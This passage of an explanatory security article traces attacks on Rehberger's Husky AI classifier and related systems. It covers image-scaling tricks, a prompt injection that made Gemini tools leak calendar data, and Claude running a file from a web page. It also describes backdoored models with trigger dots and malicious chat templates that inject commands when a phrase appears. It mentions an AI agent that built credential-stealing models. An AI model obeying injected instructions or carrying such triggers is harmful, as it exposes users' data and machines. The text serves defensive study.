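"Safe" also needs qualification. In 87% of cases, the pictures that Quiring and colleagues' program made for Pillow's bilinear method were still classified as the target after shrinking. But the program had to change so many pixels that the hidden picture showed through. In a study, 36 people always noticed it in pictures made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. They missed most of the hidden pictures made for OpenCV and TensorFlow when the pictures were shrunk more than fivefold.

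Rehberger checked the website but not the training code, which was probably vulnerable. In Embrace The Red's post on building the classifier, that code loads pictures with flow_from_directory, a function in TensorFlow's Keras interface, and doesn't set a resizing method. R Documentation's page on the R version of the function, *flow_images_from_directory*, gives the default as nearest neighbour. A reply in *ImageDataGenerator loaded images lost lots of features*, a thread on TensorFlow's forum, gives the same default for Python.

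This would undermine the cleaning that Rehberger did by hand. A prepared picture could look like a cat at full size, so he would have filed it under "nothusky", but once scaled down it would have reached the network as a husky with the wrong label. An attacker would have had to get such pictures into Bing's results and guess that they would be scaled to 128 pixels, and a handful would hardly have changed the classifier. Still, Rehberger lists poisoned training data among the attack's implications. Area scaling would have prevented this kind of poisoning too.

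### When the attack also targets the network

When changing the resizing method is impractical, Quiring and colleagues propose filtering the image before resizing it. The filter replaces each pixel that the resizing method will read with the median of the surrounding pixels. It stopped every standard attack they tried and restored the correct classification almost every time. A variant uses a random nearby pixel instead, which is faster but restores fewer correct classifications.

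Gao and colleagues tested these two filters and three detectors against an attack that hides the small perturbation of an adversarial example rather than a whole second picture. They adapted HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's verdict, to concentrate its changes on the pixels that survive resizing. Four of the five defences failed. The median filter is weak here because the attacker needs to shift the median only slightly, and a few small changes can do that. The detectors are designed to catch large distortions, which this attack does not cause.

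Gao and colleagues tested the median filter on pictures shrunk threefold with OpenCV's bilinear method, allowing 10,000 queries and a fixed amount of change. The original HopSkipJump, run directly on the network, succeeded on 33% of pictures. The adapted version succeeded on 74% with no filter and 39% with the median filter, so the filter removed most but not all of its advantage over the original. With 20,000 queries the gap widened again, as the adapted version succeeded on 67% of pictures despite the filter and the original on 53%.

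Only the random filter withstood the attack, because picking pixels at random gives them all the same weight on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should use resizing methods that are robust by design instead of adding filters. Pillow's bicubic method fits that advice reasonably well, but it doesn't protect against ordinary adversarial examples.

### Pictures that carry instructions

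In August 2025 the same weakness turned up in products built on language models. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show readable text once the software has shrunk them. The model may then follow that text as if the user had written it, an attack known as prompt injection. Trail of Bits demonstrated it on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

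In the command-line tool, a single picture caused the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack required a connected automation service that was set up to carry out the model's requests without asking the user. The user also could not see the shrunken picture, and Vertex AI Studio made the mismatch worse by displaying the full-size version.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If software must shrink a picture, it should show the user the version the model receives. The company does not consider switching to a less vulnerable resizing method a robust defence. This seems to conflict with Quiring and colleagues and with Gao and colleagues, but they were protecting a classifier's answer, while Trail of Bits was protecting the user's data from a model that can take actions. Its strongest recommendation is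 that text inside any input should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

Rehberger's own research has moved in this direction. Husky AI can only return a wrong score, but a language model connected to other software can act on a hostile input. The programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog a test from October 2024 in which Rehberger put up a web page asking the reader to download and launch a file. Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a desktop computer in a demonstration, did so, and this gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on such flaws in different AI tools. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (quoted in Willison 2025) argues that companies increasingly let untrusted model output trigger consequential actions, even though models do not reliably follow their instructions,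 especially when an attacker supplies part of the input. Rehberger warns that because nothing goes wrong most of the time, companies drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time."

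## Attacks on the model file and the tools around it

The attacks so far changed only the pictures sent to the classifier. Breaking into the machines behind the website requires no machine learning, and an intruder who succeeds can copy the model file, replace it, or hide code in it that runs on any computer that loads it.

### Stealing the file with an engineer's keys

Johann Rehberger suggests first searching a company's internal code repositories for files ending in .h5, a common format for stored models. In his example of another approach, an intruder called Mallory has broken into the Windows laptop of an engineer called Alice. Mallory finds Alice's private SSH keys, but strong passphrases protect them and could take a very long time to guess.

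Mallory doesn't need the passphrases if Alice uses an SSH agent, a program that keeps her keys unlocked after she has typed the passphrase once. Any program running under Alice's account can use the agent. Mallory lists the keys in it, finds the one for Husky AI's production server, and connects. She can then read the model file, which is enough for the gradient attacks, and overwrite it.

The damage can spread further when engineers connect through a bastion host, a guarded machine between them and the production servers. Many engineers forward their agent to it, which lets the bastion use the keys on their laptops for the next connection. An intruder with administrator rights on the bastion can use the forwarded keys of everyone connected at the time.

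Rehberger recommends granting access case by case, through temporary identities. Most of the time, an intruder on Alice's laptop would then find no key to the production server. This system takes engineering work to build, and an intruder can still get in by waiting until Alice has a job to do on the server. Locking the agent with a password when it is not in use takes less work and also reduces the time in which an intruder could use her keys.

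### Changing one number

An attacker with write access to the model file can change the classifier's answers for everyone. Rehberger began with the last neuron's bias, the constant b in score = sigmoid(z + b). He raised it from −0.043 to 1, and Shadowbunny, the plush rabbit from the earlier attacks, scored 0.08%. According to the post, he then set it to 100 and the score rose to 86%.

Those two results don't fit together. The first one gives z, the part of the sum that depends on the picture, and z should be the same in both runs:

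- Bias 1: a score of 0.0008 means z + 1 ≈ −7.1, so z ≈ −8.1.
- Bias 100: z + b ≈ 91.9, which gives a score of 100.00%.
- Bias 10: z + b ≈ 1.9, which gives a score of about 87%.

Because 0.08% is rounded, a bias of 10 could give anything from 85.9% to 87.3%, which includes the published 86.00%. So Rehberger probably used 10 and printed 100 in the code by mistake. The attack works with either number, since any bias above about 8.2 makes the model classify Shadowbunny as a husky.

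This attack's weakness is that it is indiscriminate. With a bias of 100, the model labels nearly every upload a husky, so anyone who uploaded a picture of a cat would notice. Rehberger wanted a model that gives the wrong answer only when it receives a signal.

### The purple dot

He chose a big purple dot in the lower right corner as the signal. He wanted the network to classify any picture with the dot as a husky and give all other pictures their usual scores. He loaded the finished model and trained it for 14 more rounds on a single picture with the dot, labelled as a husky.

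The dotted pictures gave promising results, but a completely white picture now scored above 70%. The training picture had a white background, so the network could have learned to associate the label with either the dot or the background. Rehberger added a plain white picture labelled "not husky" and trained on the pair for 25 rounds. The dotted pictures then passed as huskies, and white backgrounds were much less of a problem.

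The scores of ordinary pictures had also moved, mostly upwards. When Rehberger ran the altered model on his 1,316 validation images, its accuracy had fallen from the mid 80s to 71.3%. It got 378 images wrong, about 180 more than before. The average loss was 0.695, slightly worse than the 0.693 a model would get on the usual loss for yes-or-no questions if it gave every picture a score of 0.5.

A drop of that size could expose the attack. An owner who tests the live model on labelled pictures would notice it at once, and visitors might complain about the extra false huskies. Rehberger assumed an attacker without the training and test images, who might not notice the drop. That assumption favours the owner, because anyone can download husky pictures from Bing, as Rehberger did, and use them to measure or reduce the damage. He thought that mixing the dotted pictures into the original training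 data would work better than patching the model afterwards, but did not try it in this post.

To finish the attack, he copied the altered file over the original. Husky AI reads the file only when the server starts, so the attacker also has to restart the server, crash it, or wait for a restart.

### Checking the file and its predictions

Rehberger's main defence is a hash check. He computes the model file's SHA-256 hash before deployment, and the server recomputes it at startup and exits if the two differ. An attacker now has to alter both the file and the stored hash.

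An intruder who can edit both the model file and the file that stores its hash can pass the hash check. Rehberger writes that the server reads the hash from a metadata file, but his printed code has it in the program itself. His audit log shows that the model file belonged to the server's general login account. If the program belonged to the same account, one stolen login would be enough to change both the model and the hash.

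He lists this defence under signing, but a real signature would be stronger. The owner would sign the file with a private key kept off the server, so an intruder on the server could not produce a valid signature for an altered file. She could still remove the code that checks the signature if she had access to that code.

Rehberger also proposes regularly sending the same test pictures to the website and checking that their scores stay the same. This test would detect either of his alterations. A more careful backdoor might barely change ordinary scores, so the owner should compare exact scores, not just whether each picture still counts as a husky. An unchanged model should give the same picture the same score every time, and even light retraining would usually change the score at least slightly.

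### Recording who touched the file

Neither check identifies who replaced the file, so the culprit can deny it. In November 2020 Rehberger set up auditd, a Linux service that records access to chosen files. As a test, he copied the model to a temporary folder. The log entry showed the time, the account and the program that made the copy.

His rule asks for three kinds of access, r, w and a, which he explains as read, write and append. But "a" means attribute change, such as a change to the file's permissions, according to the Ubuntu *auditctl* manual for the release he used. The rule still does what he wanted, because a program has to open a file for writing before it can append to it, and "w" covers that. A more serious mistake is the misspelling "huksyai" in the printed rule's file path, which means a reader who copies the rule will not be watching the model. Rehberger must have typed it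 correctly himself, since his log shows the right path. The current Linux manual, *auditctl(8)*, also advises against this form of rule because it slows the system down.

An intruder with administrator rights can switch auditing off or delete the log, so Rehberger recommends sending the entries to another machine quickly. This preserves the record up to the break-in, but the entries only identify the account used. In his test this was "ubuntu", which several engineers might share. If Mallory had used Alice's key to log in to Alice's own account, the activity would be logged under Alice's account, and she could truthfully deny responsibility. Rehberger suggests comparing the entries with login times and sending engineers regular summaries of activity so that they can spot misuse, such as logins they didn't make.

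### A notebook that ran code when opened

The SSH example requires the attacker to compromise the laptop. While building the classifier, Rehberger found one way to do this. He edited his Jupyter notebooks in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, using its Python extension. A notebook contains code that should run only when the user starts it. The file also stores the output of earlier runs, including error messages.

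Johann Rehberger (2020) explains in *CVE 2020-16977* that the extension displayed error messages without escaping them. Escaping makes a web page display special characters as text instead of treating them as code. Without it, JavaScript in an error message ran when the message was displayed. An attacker could put such a message in a notebook file and send it to someone. If a notebook fetched data from a server, an attacker who controlled that data could also trigger an error containing the script.

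The CVE Program's *Visual Studio Code Python Extension Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020), the public record of the flaw, describes only the first route. The victim has to open a crafted file, and the attacker can then run any code with the victim's rights. The record gives the flaw a severity of 7.0 out of 10. Rehberger reported it on 25 August 2020, a week before he started the series. Microsoft disclosed it seven weeks after his report, having changed how the extension displays notebooks.

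For Husky AI, this would have opened a direct path to the model. Rehberger used the editor's remote feature to work on his Linux machine over SSH, so code running on his laptop could have tried to connect to it the same way.

### Pickle files

Model files can contain code too. Many machine learning programs save their models with pickle, a Python format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. One instruction fetches a function by name and another calls it, so a file can make Python run almost anything, including operating system commands.

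Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) introduced Fickling, a tool that can inspect pickle files and add code to them. In August 2022 Rehberger tried it on a two-year-old file from StyleGAN2-ADA, the program that had generated his fake husky images. He inserted a command and then used the file to generate new images. The command ran and the images came out as usual, so a user would have seen nothing wrong. He had made the file in Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's computers. Colab keeps projects separate, but many users connect their Google Drive, and code in a malicious file could then read the files stored there.

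The inserted code can also secretly alter the model itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes one such technique, called Sleepy Pickle. The targets are the people who later use the model, as with the purple dot.

### A Husky AI file with a program inside

Husky AI's model is stored in a format from the Keras library, not as a pickle file. This format can also carry code, in a Lambda layer, which holds a Python function of the developer's choice. In May 2024 Rehberger added a Lambda layer to the original model. Its function printed a message, downloaded a picture from his server and sent the server the computer's name. The function ran as soon as he loaded the file, because Keras calls each layer while it rebuilds the network.

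The function passed the network's values on unchanged, so the scores would have stayed the same and regular prediction tests would have missed the backdoor. The hash check would have caught it before Keras opened the file.

Rehberger then ran ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI. It flagged the Lambda layer as an "unsafe operator" of medium severity. That rating is based on the type of layer, and Rehberger thought that downloading a file from a remote server might deserve a higher one. He advised investigating every flagged file. Someone has since uploaded a version of Husky AI with a Lambda layer to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as a test case for scanners. Its page there, *Unsafe model*, warns that the layer runs code when the model is loaded.

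Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks the loading of Lambda layers. In 2024 it covered only the newer .keras format. Rehberger recommended saving models in that format, checking hashes or signatures, scanning files, and loading untrusted models in an isolated environment.

### How safe mode has failed since

The gap for older formats was officially listed as a vulnerability in September 2025. According to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), Keras silently ignored safe mode for .h5 files, even if the user had explicitly asked for it. The Keras documentation mentioned the limit, but the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none had expected this behavior. Version 3.11.3 fixed the flaw.

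The newer format has had trouble as well:

- OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) records that a crafted .keras file could get around safe mode in versions 3.0.0 to 3.10.0.
- In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the file's own configuration switches safe mode off and a Lambda layer then runs the attacker's code.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a different layer type in version 3.13.0, which loads a second model of the attacker's choosing. That model's code runs when the user asks for a prediction.
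- Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* concerns version 3.14.0. Some functions that rebuild layers outside the normal loading process treated an unset safe mode as if the user had turned it off.

Rehberger's advice to prefer .keras was sound when he gave it, and the format is still better protected than the old one. But safe mode has failed too often to justify loading a stranger's file on a machine that holds anything valuable. Isolation protects better because it limits the damage even when the attacker uses an unreported flaw.

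### Malicious models on public sites

In 2020 Rehberger worried about an intruder replacing his model file. Developers now routinely download other people's models, so an attacker can publish a malicious file and wait for someone to download it. Estimates of how many such files exist differ enormously, mainly because they count different things.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. The count includes harmless models with unusual layers, because the company flags any ability to run code. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts only models with working malicious code, such as programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control. *DITTO* (2026) looked at 10,023 recent and popular repositories and found pickle-based files in 9.3% of them, but Hugging Face's scanner had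 labelled very few of those files unsafe. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün searched all 3.27 million public repositories for attacks in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with any unsafe or suspicious finding | 51,700 |
| JFrog, 2026 | Models with working malicious code | 495 |
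| *DITTO*, October 2026 | Pickle files labelled unsafe, in popular repositories | 21 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF repositories | 5 |

Clearly malicious models therefore seem rare. JFrog counted 1.4 million new models on Hugging Face in 2025, so even if all 495 had been among them, that would be about one in 2,800. But the 495 are only the ones that someone detected. In an early scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports at least two malicious models that evaded detection. Hugging Face has since added more scanners. Since October 2025, users also see VirusTotal's results next to a file before downloading it (VirusTotal, 2025).

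Attackers have meanwhile found methods that don't need the model file to run code by itself. Two of the five repositories that Düzgün found had a Windows trojan attached after the end of the model's data, which loading programs never read. On 26 November 2026 the attacker changed the chat template, a small script in the file that prepares each prompt. The new template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if a user copied and ran it.

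The other three repositories work more like the purple dot. When the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template inserts a false system instruction to download and execute a script, aimed at an AI agent that can run commands. Without the phrase, the template adds nothing, so testing the model's ordinary answers would not reveal the trigger.

Such files are also getting easier to make. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a JFrog investigation of an AI agent that published fake models designed to steal login details. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and leaked the agent's keys. A second model, uploaded five hours later, contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

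A malicious model can remain available elsewhere after one site removes it. Hugging Face had disabled Düzgün's five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, because its SHA-256 hash matched the malicious file's.
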